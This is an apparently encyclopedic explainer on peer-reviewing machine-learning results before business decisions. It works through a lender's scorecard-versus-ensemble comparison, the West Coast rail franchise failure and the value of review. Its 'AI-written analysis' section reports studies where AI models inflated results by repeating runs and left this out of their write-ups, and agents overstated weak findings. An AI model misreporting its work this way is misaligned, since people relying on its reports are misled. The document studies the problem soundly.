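# Peer review and independent challenge of machine-learning results before high-stakes business decisions

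## What a machine-learning result is and what a reviewer is asked to judge

A machine-learning result is a prediction, ranking, score or performance claim from a model that learned its behaviour from data. Banks use such results to decide who gets a loan, and other firms use them to set prices, buy assets or choose a strategy. In peer review, a competent colleague or outsider who did not produce the work examines it, ideally before the organisation acts on it. The practice is older than machine learning. Government analysts and bank supervisors developed much of its vocabulary for spreadsheets and statistical scorecards, and now apply it to models whose inner rules no person wrote.

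### From past cases to a decision

The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners with text dating from 2007, describes these steps in lending. The modeller starts with a sample of past accounts and marks each one good or bad. For ordinary borrowers, "bad" usually means a payment 90 days or more overdue, a debt the lender has written off, or a public record such as a bankruptcy. A typical sample holds at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the modeller has to infer it.

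Training means adjusting the numbers inside the model until its output agrees as closely as possible with the known outcomes. The inputs are things the lender knows when the applicant applies, such as past payment record, current debt and years at the same address. (If a fact from after that date slips in, the model has an advantage it will never have in use. This is one form of data leakage.)

A model's close fit to its training cases is weak evidence that it will predict new ones well. Writing about medical prediction in *When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts*, Janse, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2025) explain that a modeller who keeps whichever inputs work best in the development data may be keeping quirks of that data that the wider population does not share. Statisticians call this overfitting. The usual remedy is to hold some cases back. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government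 Analysis Function's guide to assuring the quality of analysis, advises that modellers normally design a model on one portion of the data, check it on a second, and test the final version on a third, the test set, which played no part in the design. The test set has to be separate from the second portion because a modeller who tries twenty versions and keeps the one that does best on the second portion will tend to keep one that did well there partly by chance.

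In machine learning, "validation data" means the second portion, which is still part of development, but in conventional statistics it means what machine-learning practitioners call test data, as Janse and colleagues show in a table of equivalent terms. A reviewer who reads that a model "performed well on validation data" therefore has to ask which meaning is intended.

The modeller can use the test set to measure discrimination and calibration, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Discrimination is how well the model tells future defaulters from good payers. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen good payer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated,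 about 5% of the applicants given a 5% risk default.

A lender turns a score into a decision by setting a cut-off. If higher scores mean safer borrowers, it lends at or above the cut-off and refuses credit below it. Managers choose the cut-off by weighing the revenue from approving more people against the extra bad loans, as the FDIC describes. Some banks also set a band of scores within which a person looks at the application again.

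A default rate means little without the approval rate beside it, since any lender with a working scorecard can cut defaults by refusing more people. A fair comparison of two models has each approve the same share of applicants. Only the ranking of applicants then matters, because adding ten points to every score would raise the cut-off by ten points and change nobody's outcome. But a lender that charges riskier borrowers more needs the default probabilities themselves to be accurate, a property called calibration.

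### The range from conventional to learned models

In a conventional analytical model, people specify the structure. For example, a person wrote every formula in a spreadsheet that calculates monthly repayments, and someone else can check each one by hand. A deep neural network that detects eye disease in photographs is at the other extreme, since its makers choose a general architecture and the data determine nearly everything else. Most models that businesses use fall between the two.

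Black (2018), in *Demystifying Big Data and Machine Learning for Healthcare*, describes how two Harvard informaticists, Andrew Beam and Isaac Kohane, tried to place medical tools along such a range, from rules of thumb to deep learning. More data and less human guidance move a tool towards the deep-learning end. Beam and Kohane found no threshold at which a model becomes machine learning. They counted even the Framingham Risk Score, a simple heart-risk calculator, as a modest case of machine learning because its weights came from the records of more than 5,300 patients.

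Logistic regression, the standard method behind credit scorecards, sits near the middle. With twelve inputs it estimates the probability of default as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂x₁₂

The x's are the applicant's details and the b's are coefficients. A person decided to use twelve inputs and to add up their effects, and the thirteen coefficients came from the data. How far the result counts as "learned" depends on how the modeller built it. In *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separate two versions that use the same equation. In the statistical version, experts choose the candidate inputs and the form before the analysis, while in the machine-learning version an algorithm may select the inputs from a longer list and tunes the settings for predictive performance.

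Lenders know that a conventional scorecard adds up points for each input, so the value it gives one input doesn't depend on the others. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who is using 85% of the available credit. The scorecard gives that 85% the same value whether the applicant has a clean fifteen-year credit history or a two-year history with recent missed payments. The other inputs only add or subtract their own points.

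An ensemble of decision trees has no such restriction. A single tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no splits. It might first split them by whether they use more than 80% of their credit, and then split only the heavy users by the length of their credit history. Each applicant ends up in a small group with its own estimate of risk. An ensemble combines the estimates of many such trees, often hundreds. The training procedure picks the splits, so the effect of one input can depend on all the others without anyone specifying that it should. But an ensemble has no list of coefficients to read. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, give this as a reason why tree ensembles made interpretation a bigger problem in credit scoring, where logistic regression became the default by the 1990s and has kept its place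 in regulated retail lending.

A reviewer has no good reason to presume that a more flexible model will or won't predict better, because the answer varies by case. Kanziga and colleagues cite a benchmark of 41 methods on several credit datasets, in which ensembles gained a consistent three to five points of AUC (on a scale where 100 is perfect). Hu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis of 145 comparisons in medicine, all at low risk of bias, in which machine learning showed no advantage over logistic regression.

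Official guidance differs in what it covers. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider novel and fast-changing, but it covers logistic scorecards and tree ensembles. In the British civil service, the Government Analysis Function requires assurance of all analysis, however simple, with effort in proportion to the risk.

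### An invented lender

This invented example uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A lender approves 10,000 loans a year and loses £6,000 on each one that defaults. Its current scorecard is a logistic regression with twelve inputs, and 4.0% of the loans it approves default. The lender's data scientists propose replacing it with an ensemble of decision trees. On a test set, at the same approval rate, 3.4% of the loans the ensemble approves default. The ensemble would add £150,000 a year to running costs.

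| | Present scorecard | Proposed ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 4.0% | 3.4% (on the test set) |
| Defaults a year | 400 | 340 |
| Loss from defaults | £2,400,000 | £2,040,000 |
| Extra running cost | – | £150,000 |
| Total | £2,400,000 | £2,190,000 |

On these figures the lender avoids 60 defaults and saves £360,000, of which it keeps £210,000 after paying for the system. The break-even point is more useful to a reviewer. The running cost equals the loss on 25 defaults, or 0.25 percentage points on 10,000 loans, so the ensemble pays for itself as long as its default rate in use stays below 3.75%. More than half of the measured improvement could disappear before the system lost money.

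### Kinds of checking

Suppose the lender asks someone to look into the 3.4%. The reviewer can verify the work by checking that it meets its specification and is free of errors. The reviewer can also judge its fitness for purpose, which is whether it answers the question that the decision depends on. In *Verification, validation and testing*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides, Jackson expresses this contrast for software as "are we building the software right?" and "are we building the right software?"

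A model can pass every test of its code and still be unfit for its purpose. For example, if some defaults cost the lender £500 and others £50,000, a model that screens out many of the small ones but lets through a few of the large ones could lose money. Glover (2014), in *Verification and Validation for the AQuA Book*, a paper from the UK's defence laboratory, observes that errors often originate in how analysts conceived the work. Rerunning the code will not find such errors. In Glover's account, competent people judge fitness for purpose together on the evidence, and the person who commissioned the work has to be one of them.

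British guidance calls this second kind of checking "validation". American bank supervisors use the word more broadly, for a formal assessment of whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and what its limits are, which includes finding errors. Validation is independent when the assessors are separate from the developers. In a bank, independent validation normally comes before a model's first use.

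Peer review can be much lighter. The Government Analysis Function lists it as one of several assurance activities, alongside the analyst's own tests and reconciling results with independent sources. At the invented lender, a data scientist from another team might spend two days rerunning the comparison and questioning the choice of test set. A validation unit would take longer, examine the design, the data and the planned use, and put its findings in writing. In either case, the British rule requires the analyst and the person who formally assures the work to be different people, even in a small project, where one person may hold several roles.

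Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, internal auditors check whether the bank manages its models rigorously and whether staff follow its policies, generally without repeating the validation. At the lender, they would ask whether the validation took place and what was done about its findings. The terms are not used consistently, though. The FDIC allows an auditor with the right technical skills to carry out the validation, and in project finance a "model audit" is a detailed check of a spreadsheet's logic and formulas. Whatever the review is called, the American regulators also want "effective challenge", which requires critics with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

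### The four claims

When the data scientists tell the lender's credit committee that the ensemble "cuts defaults to 3.4%", they are making four claims, and a reviewer has to judge each one.

1. The computation is right. The code read the correct files, it counted defaults by the lender's own definition, and a second person who runs it gets 3.4% again.
2. The measured gain is real. The 0.6 points come from a better ranking of applicants. They would not if the test set were small and the ensemble lucky, if leakage had helped it, or if the lender had measured the scorecard's 4.0% on a different set of loans.
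3. The gain will hold in use. Next year's applicants may differ from those in the test set. There is also a gap in the evidence from the start, because a lender usually observes repayment only on loans it has made, as Sudjianto and Burakov note. The ensemble would approve some people whom the scorecard refuses, and about them the lender has little or no record.
4. The gain justifies the decision. The saving has to exceed the running cost, and a lower default rate at the same approval rate has to be what the lender wants.

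Each claim can be false even if the ones before it are true. The code may be correct even though the gain is due to chance in the sample. Or the gain may be real on last year's applicants but shrink to 0.2 points on next year's, in which case the lender pays £150,000 to avoid 20 defaults and saves only £120,000. Checking the first claim is verification, and a good programmer can do most of it. The fourth claim concerns fitness for purpose, and judging it takes someone who knows the business. The second and third require statistical skill and some knowledge of where the data came from and who is likely to apply next.

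Approval for one use does not carry over to another. The Federal Reserve warns in its guidance that a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if people misapply it. The lender's comparison, for instance, covers only how well the ensemble ranks applicants. If the lender later used the same scores to set interest rates, it would rely on their calibration, which the comparison did not test.

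## Why practitioners want results challenged before anyone acts on them

A model's builders normally check their own work, but some practitioners want someone else to challenge it too. They argue that builders miss some of their own errors, and that an error costs much less to fix before a decision than after it. They argue mostly from experience, often from a single embarrassing mistake or failed project, and some of them sell reviews for a living.

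### What a second person can notice

Square's *Peer Reviews for Data Science*, by a data scientist at the payments company, describes a mistake from the author's first job in the industry. The author had analysed an A/B test, an experiment that gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of customers. The author spent an hour explaining the result, which mattered for the whole company's revenue, to a dozen engineers. While rereading the code afterwards to answer their questions, the author noticed an inner join that should have been a left join.

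Left joins and inner joins both combine two tables, such as a list of customers in an experiment and a list of payments. A left join keeps every customer on the first list, including those who paid nothing. An inner join keeps only customers who appear on both lists, so it drops those who paid nothing. Suppose 1,000 customers get version A and 100 of them spend £50 each, while another 1,000 get version B and 150 of them spend £40 each. Version A earns £5 per customer and version B earns £6. After an inner join, the averages are £50 for A and £40 for B, so A wrongly appears to be the better version.

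In the real case, the corrected code led to the same conclusion, which the author attributes to luck. People who only hear the results can't see this kind of mistake, and the code runs without any warning. The builder may also miss it on rereading if they still believe whatever caused it. Square names wrong assumptions about the data as a common cause of errors, such as assuming that no customer appears twice or that few values are missing. A colleague may not share those assumptions. Still, the author found this error alone, and Square gives no figures for how many more errors its reviewers catch.

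Builders can also mistake chance patterns for findings. The consultancy Coppelia makes this argument in *What is a data science peer review?*, an advertisement for its own review service. It warns that businesses spend millions on statistical work without a second opinion, and that a false finding can lead them to launch a poor algorithm or keep paying for a project that is unlikely to deliver. The statistical point is sound. If an analyst tests ten useless ideas, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a real effect, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. A reviewer can check for this problem by asking how many ideas the analyst tried.

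Review can have benefits even when it finds no errors. BBVA AI Factory's *Who will validate my model?* (2021) gives two reasons for the review scheme at the Spanish bank's data science centre. One is quality. The other is that reviewers learn about projects without joining their daily work, and the team under review has to document its decisions well enough for outsiders to follow them. Square similarly discourages fixed pairs of reviewers so that knowledge spreads through the whole team. BBVA was still trying the scheme on three pilot projects when it published this account, so it could report its intentions but few results.

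### The West Coast rail franchise

The best-documented British case for checking models began in January 2012, when the Department for Transport invited bids to run trains between London and Glasgow for more than 13 years. The companies that run such franchises have little capital of their own, so a bidder could promise the government large payments and then go bust if passenger numbers fell short. To protect itself, the Department could require a bidder's parent group to commit a loan. In August it announced that First Group had beaten Virgin, which had held the franchise since 1997, and Virgin went to court. According to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), officials discovered errors in the loan calculation while preparing their defence, and the Department cancelled the competition in October.

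The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), by a business executive who sat on the Department's board, describes how officials planned to set the loan using a model with 500 economic scenarios. They would raise the loan until the bidder defaulted in no more than 22 scenarios (4.4%). But they had built the model to work out how franchise payments should adjust to changes in national income, and the auditors found that it had no extra quality assurance when officials started using it to set loans.

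Officials didn't realise that the model's output was in constant prices and needed adjusting for inflation, so the loan figures were nearly 50% too low. The model also assumed that a 1% change in national income changes revenue by 1.4%, but the Department had told bidders it would use 1.8% when it adjusted their revenue forecasts for risk. The higher figure would have produced significantly larger loans.

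The competition might have failed even with a perfect model, because a committee of senior officials departed from the published method, set the loans by its own judgement and treated the two bidders inconsistently. Internal and external quality assurance had identified significant risks, but the pressure to finish on time outweighed these warnings.

The auditors put the cost by December 2012 at £8.9 million, of which £4.3 million went on advisers for the reviews that followed the cancellation. Two months later the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs that examines government spending, put the direct cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more, mostly compensation to bidders (UK Parliament, *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition*, 2013). Each of the four bidders had spent an estimated £10 million on its bid, which fits the £40 million that Out-Law, a legal news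 service, reported as the likely cost of reimbursing them. The Department had saved money by not hiring outside financial advisers, and the MPs concluded that such savings had cost tens of millions of pounds.

The collapse led to a wider inquiry into government models, according to the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022). Two heads of the civil service asked Nick Macpherson of the Treasury to lead it. His final report, HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013), found that hundreds of models influenced policy. Many departments already used internal peer review, but practice varied widely. His eight recommendations included asking departments to match the checking of each important model to the risks of its use, and to disclose when lack of time had prevented this. He also wanted one senior person to be responsible for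 each model throughout its life.

The first edition of the *AQuA Book* followed in 2015, and the Government Analysis Function added machine learning and AI to the 2025 edition. The West Coast model was conventional, but people can misapply a learned model in the same way.

### AI-written analysis

A newer argument is that AI can produce a data analysis within moments, but checking it may remain slow. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) explains that a person may have to read the original sources, examine the assumptions or reproduce the result, even if the analysis turns out to be sound. A brief answer may still contain one assumption that takes days to investigate. More capable models can help with checking, but they also produce more material and take people into fields they know less well. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) similarly argues that as physics analyses grow more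 complex, checking an AI agent's work becomes as hard as doing it by hand.

The clearest measurements come from software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had called for twice as many merged pull requests (proposed code changes, which colleagues usually review before accepting) per engineer. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-authored. The load on each reviewer had doubled. Automated tools reviewed more of the changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers typically looked at a smaller share of AI-written changes than of others, with a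 median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

It isn't clear that the lighter review did any harm. He and colleagues found no rise in how often developers reversed changes or fixed them later. The closer reading may have been unnecessary, or some errors may not have surfaced yet. The second possibility is more worrying for analysis, because users notice when a program crashes, but a wrong forecast of loan defaults looks like a right one until borrowers stop paying.

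Relying on an AI-written report without checking it is risky because the report may play down or omit weaknesses in the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper that neither had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score, and their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye aren't sure whether to call this cheating or confusion, but they had to check every result themselves.

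In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The original authors then graded the resulting papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Among other faults, the agents presented negative results as real findings when their datasets were too small to support them. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though Kirgis and colleagues considered the papers unambiguously poor.

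Both studies used problems much harder than most business analysis, so their failure rates don't apply to a routine sales forecast. Results from newer models still need checking. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### Objections

Review takes time and money, and it delays the benefits of a good model. Advocates reply that the effort should depend on the stakes. The Government Analysis Function sees no need to spend months checking simple analysis that will have little influence on a decision, and Square expects most of its reviews to take about an hour. But Square warns that nobody can tell in advance whether a mistake in a simple query will have a small or large effect, as the join error illustrates. It is therefore safer to base the amount of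 review on the decision at stake than on how simple the work looks.

Competent reviewers are also scarce. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed days of an expert's time. Hurried or poorly matched reviewers may not be a good substitute. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Square argues that a reviewer needs much less time than the builder did, because the reviewer can skip the dead ends and check only the assumptions and findings that turned out to matter. This is reasonable for one analysis, but it doesn't help much if the number of analyses doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same.

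A live experiment, if it is run well, is better evidence than any reviewer's opinion about whether a model's gain will hold in use, and some managers would rather run one than debate the results. A lender, for example, could use a new model for a random 5% of applicants and compare default rates. However, loans take months to go bad, and some decisions, such as buying a competitor, can't be tested this way. Random assignment also doesn't prevent mistakes in the analysis. The Square error came from a faulty join in the analysis of a live experiment.

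### What a review is worth

A simple formula shows how much an organisation should be willing to pay. Let p be the chance that the work contains a serious error, d the detection rate for such errors, L the loss if the organisation acts on one, and C the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With a review, the errors that the reviewer misses still cost p × (1 − d) × L on average, and the organisation also pays C. The difference is the value of the review:

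value = p × d × L − C

If there is a 10% chance of a serious error, the reviewer finds 30% of such errors, and a bad decision would lose £2 million, then review prevents an expected loss of £60,000 (p × d × L), and the organisation can justify spending up to that amount on it. A two-day check costing £2,000 would pay for itself even if only one analysis in 300 contained a serious error, provided the check still found 30% of such errors.

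C has to include the cost of delay. The lender in the earlier example expected its new model to save £210,000 a year after running costs, so each month of waiting costs it £17,500 if the model is as good as its builders believe.

The £60,000 depends on assumptions that may not hold, and each row of this table changes one of them.

| Change to the example | Most the review is worth |
|---|---|
| No change | £60,000 |
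| The chance of a serious error is 2% | £12,000 |
| Managers act on only half of the errors the reviewer finds | £30,000 |
| The reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of sound work, losing £200,000 each time | £51,000 |
| Another reviewer, who finds 30% of what is left, has already checked the work | £42,000 |

The formula also assumes that the organisation can correct an error in time to avoid the whole loss and cares only about the average outcome. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost £2 million should pay more than £60,000. So should a firm that values the shared knowledge BBVA hopes for, because the formula leaves that benefit out. Because p and d are usually guesses, the formula is more useful for ruling out absurd spending than for setting a budget.

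By the same arithmetic, the expected loss from missed errors grows when one reviewer has more analyses to check. Suppose AI doubles the number of such analyses, and the reviewer, with half as long for each, finds 15% of the serious errors instead of 30%. The reviewer still prevents £60,000 of expected loss in total, but the expected loss from errors that get through rises from £140,000 to £340,000.

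The assumption that managers will act on the reviewer's findings is easy to overlook. If they ignore every finding, the review is worth −C, however good the reviewer is. At the Department for Transport, people identified serious risks before the award, but the competition went ahead on schedule.

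## How a review is carried out, step by step

A reviewer can use ten steps to check the claim that the tree ensemble would cut the invented lender's default rate from 4.0% to 3.4%. The review starts with the decision and ends with a written finding that somebody has to answer. The early steps are quick and can end a project in an afternoon, so it makes sense to finish them before spending days rebuilding a calculation.

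### The decision, the data and the split

The reviewer first needs a short statement of what the lender does now, what it will do if the result holds, and how large a gain would justify the change. If none exists, the reviewer and the builders should write one together. Here the lender would replace the scorecard for all new applicants, keep the approval rate the same, and expect to save more than the system costs.

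The reviewer then compares the decision with the target, which is the outcome the model predicts. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a checklist for scientific research that uses machine learning, points out that a target is usually an imperfect stand-in for what people care about, such as grade averages for academic performance. Suppose the ensemble predicts whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind within the first year of a four-year loan. A borrower who stops paying in month 14 counts as good, although the lender loses money. At this step the reviewer judges only whether a correct result would settle the question, because if it wouldn't, there is little point in checking the code.

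In the second step, the builders hand over a list of data sources, a definition of every field, and the number of records they dropped and why. *Peer Reviewing Data Science Projects*, a checklist for small teams by the consultant Palachy, suggests asking how the builders drew the sample and how closely it resembles the data the model will receive in use. Its examples include a sample collected in spring for a model that launches in winter, and a client who joined two weeks ago and so barely appears in the data.

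The reviewer should also trace some individual loans back to the original records. Suppose "years at the same address" is blank for everyone who applied through a broker, and the builders replaced the blanks with zeros. The ensemble would treat these applicants as having just moved. If an error affects 10% of the records, a random check of 20 loans has an 88% chance of including at least one affected record. If it affects 1%, the chance is only 18%. Finding no errors in the check therefore makes a widespread error unlikely, but it is weak evidence against a rare one.

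In the third step, the reviewer checks the split between training and test data, using the code that made the split and the date and applicant number of every loan. The reviewer confirms that no applicant appears on both sides, that the test loans are more recent than the training loans, and that the builders used only the training data to calculate any averages for filling in missing values. These checks guard against some of the many forms of data leakage. If the split is sound, the 3.4% is at least an estimate for applicants the model has never seen.

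The final code doesn't show how many versions the builders tried. *Model Review*, the payments company Cash App's description of its own practice, gives this as a reason to review more than code. Cash App's shared training software automatically records the settings, data, code version and results of every run, so a reviewer can see the failed attempts too. If the lender's data scientists compared thirty versions on the test set and kept the best, the reviewer should treat 3.4% as optimistic and ask for a test on fresh loans.

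### Re-running the code and rebuilding the result

The fourth step is reproduction, which means running the builders' code again on the same data. The reviewer needs the exact versions of the code and data, a list of the software packages, and preferably one script that produces every figure. This can be harder than it sounds. Kapoor and colleagues describe two journal editors who spent 13 months trying to reproduce 12 machine-learning papers on children's life outcomes and succeeded with seven. Even installing the right package versions was difficult.

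If the reviewer gets 3.4% again, the figure came from this code and this data. That rules out a typing error in the presentation or a forgotten manual correction, but the code may still be wrong. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), researchers organised by the Institute for Replication re-examined 110 papers, nearly all with code and data attached, and reproduced about 85% of the results. Yet about 25% of the papers contained coding errors, such as large-scale duplication of observations, and the researchers think they missed others. The faulty join in the Square example would also have produced the same wrong averages on every run.

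The fifth step, reconstruction, can expose such errors. The reviewer writes the calculation from scratch, using the raw data and a written description of the method, without looking at the builders' code and ideally in different software.

*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from investment. A backtest calculates what a trading strategy would have earned on past prices, and analysts usually run it on a ready-made program called an engine. The team ran 15 strategies on five engines, including one they wrote themselves, using five years of prices for 180 large American companies. All five engines gave identical returns on the one strategy without trading costs. Among the other 14, returns differed between engines by less than 0.5% on 11 strategies and by up to 3.7% on the three that traded heavily or at high cost.

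The team found the worst errors while getting the engines to work together. Backtrader, one of the five, divides the commission rate by 100 unless the user changes a setting, so an analyst who enters 0.18% gets a simulation that charges 0.0018%. The resulting chart of portfolio value looked plausible. NautilusTrader, which the team eventually excluded, stopped after 62 of 1,258 trading days without any error message. Re-running either program would have given the same wrong answer. The team found seven defects in three engines, mainly by comparing the engines' outputs.

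Two versions can disagree without either being wrong. Some engines recorded the portfolio's starting value before the first purchase and others after it, which alone made a difference of 0.18%. The reviewer has to trace each gap to its cause. Yin and colleagues recommend at least two alternative engines, because different pairs disagreed for different reasons. They also warn that engines can agree perfectly on a strategy that is overfitted to past prices.

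When reviewers at the Institute for Replication rebuilt 23 social science analyses in other statistical software, they found major differences in three and minor ones in ten. This work is slow for people, but AI agents can now do some of it. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents rewrote ten published analyses in Python or R and matched the main results almost exactly. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a looser kind of reconstruction, in which an agent receives only the research question and the data, chooses its own method, and reports a conclusion to compare with the original.

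The lender's reviewer can check the result without rebuilding the whole ensemble. A sensible first step is to take the ensemble's score for each test applicant and write a new program that approves the safest applicants, matches them to the repayment records and counts the defaults. If the stakes justify it, the reviewer can then train a second model with a different method. If that model reaches a default rate of 3.5%, the gain probably doesn't come from a quirk in the builders' code. If it gets no lower than 4.0%, the reviewer should find out what the ensemble is using that the second model isn't. Neither test will catch a mistake in data that both models use.

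### Comparing with the baseline

For the sixth step, the reviewer needs both models' scores for every applicant in the test set. The scorecard is the baseline, and the comparison should be fair. If the lender last fitted it six years ago, part of the ensemble's advantage may come from newer data. Suppose the reviewer refits the same twelve inputs on the ensemble's training data and the scorecard's default rate drops to 3.7%. The ensemble then avoids only 30 more defaults than the refitted scorecard. Avoiding those defaults saves £180,000, which leaves £30,000 a year after running costs. Refitting the scorecard would give the lender the other half of the improvement at almost no cost.

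Suppose, though, that refitting makes no difference and the gain is still 0.6 points. The next question is how much of it could be luck. If each model's default rate comes from 10,000 approved test loans, and the reviewer treats the two sets as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.040 × 0.960 / 10,000 + 0.034 × 0.966 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0027

or 0.27 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.6, from about 0.1 to 1.1 points.

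This interval excludes zero, so the builders can correctly call the gain statistically significant, but it includes gains below the break-even point of 0.25 points. At the low end, the lender would avoid 10 defaults and lose £90,000 a year on the system. At the high end, it would avoid 110 defaults and save £510,000 a year after paying for the system. If the true gain were at break-even, a test like this would show a gain of 0.6 points or more about one time in ten. The lender might reasonably go ahead, since the best estimate is a net saving, but its credit committee should know that the system could lose money.

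A paired comparison usually gives a narrower interval from the same data. Both models score the same applicants and approve many of the same people. Borrowers whom both approve can't make one model look better than the other, so only the loans on which the models disagree matter, which lenders call the swap set. Experian's *Use of Swap Sets to Measure Impact of Model Changes* (2018) defines "swap-outs" as customers whom only the old model would approve and "swap-ins" as those whom only the new one would.

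Suppose the test set contains 14,000 loans made when the lender's cut-off was looser, so the lender knows how all of them turned out. Each model approves the 10,000 loans it scores as safest.

| Who approves the loan | Loans | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 8,500 | 250 |
| Only the scorecard (swap-outs) | 1,500 | 150 |
| Only the ensemble (swap-ins) | 1,500 | 90 |

The scorecard has 400 defaults in total and the ensemble 340, as before. The 250 shared defaults are in both totals and cancel out. In general,

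Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where A and B are the two models' default counts. The calculation for independent samples leaves out the last term. With defaults this rare, the standard error of the number avoided is roughly the square root of the number of defaults that can affect it. That is √(400 + 340), or about 27, for independent samples, but only √(150 + 90), or about 15, for the paired comparison. The paired 95% interval is therefore about 30 to 90 defaults avoided, or 0.3 to 0.9 points. All of it lies above break-even.

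The benefit of pairing depends on how much the models agree. If they shared fewer than about 210 defaults, the bottom of the paired interval would fall below 25 again. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which concerns tests of language models, calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance, because even unrelated models tend to score high or low on the same questions. The reduction varies widely. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026), which compares image models' results on clean and altered pictures, pairing reduced the standard error by about 40% for digital damage but by less than 10% under the most extreme conditions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that pairing could even widen an interval if one model tended to succeed where the other failed.

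Pairing deals only with luck in the sample. The lender still has no repayment records for people it refused even under the looser cut-off.

### Slices and assumptions

An average gain can hide a loss for some customers, so in the seventh step the reviewer measures the gain separately on subgroups of the data. Suppose that, of the 10,000 loans, 9,000 go to employees and 1,000 to self-employed people. The ensemble prevents 80 defaults among the employees but causes 20 more among the self-employed, so the total is still 60 fewer. If the lender raises the self-employed share to 30%, the same rates give about 62 fewer defaults among employees and 60 more among the self-employed, a net reduction of only about 2.

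The reviewer should choose the slices before seeing the results, because among twenty slices one or two will probably look bad by chance. Estimates for small slices also have wide intervals, so an apparent loss among 1,000 borrowers is a reason to collect more data before drawing a firm conclusion.

In the eighth step, the reviewer tests how much the gain depends on the builders' choices. The builders list these choices, such as which loans they excluded and how they defined default, and the reviewer changes one at a time and repeats the comparison. When the Institute for Replication had researchers try reasonable alternatives on published papers, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. The figure was 45% when the researchers changed the outcome measure, although this came from only 96 reanalyses. That is a good reason for the lender's reviewer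 to start with the definition of default and check whether the gain holds at 60 days overdue instead of 90.

Many tree ensembles use random numbers in training, so a different starting number, or seed, produces a slightly different model. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes training both models several times, with the same seed for both each time, and recording the difference between their results. If the lender's gain ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 points across ten seeds, and the builders have presented one of the best runs, the committee should see the average gain.

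### From defaults to money, and the written finding

In the ninth step, the reviewer expresses the result in pounds, with help from someone in finance. The reviewer should find out where the builders got the £6,000 loss per default and the £150,000 running cost, and check how the result changes if those figures are wrong.

| Change to the builders' figures | Defaults needed to break even | Net saving if 60 are avoided |
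|---|---|---|
| No change | 25 | £210,000 |
| Each default costs £4,000 | 38 | £90,000 |
| Each default costs £2,500 | 60 | £0 |
| The system costs £300,000 a year to run | 50 | £60,000 |
| Each swap-in earns £50 a year less interest than the loan it replaces | 38 | £135,000 |

A reviewer who looked only at default rates would miss the last row. Safer borrowers often pay lower rates or borrow less, and across 1,500 swapped loans a difference of £50 per loan comes to £75,000 a year. This step can show that an accurate model isn't worth buying, or that a small gain is worthwhile because each error is expensive.

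The tenth step is to write the finding down. The reviewer should identify the claim and the exact versions of the model and data, list what they ran and what they only read, and explain how each problem affects the decision. For the lender, the reviewer might write that the gain is real on the test loans and probably exceeds break-even, that the ensemble may do worse for self-employed applicants, and that nobody has checked the £6,000 against recent losses. They could recommend using the ensemble for employees and keeping the scorecard for everyone else until there is more data. Each open point needs a named person and a date.

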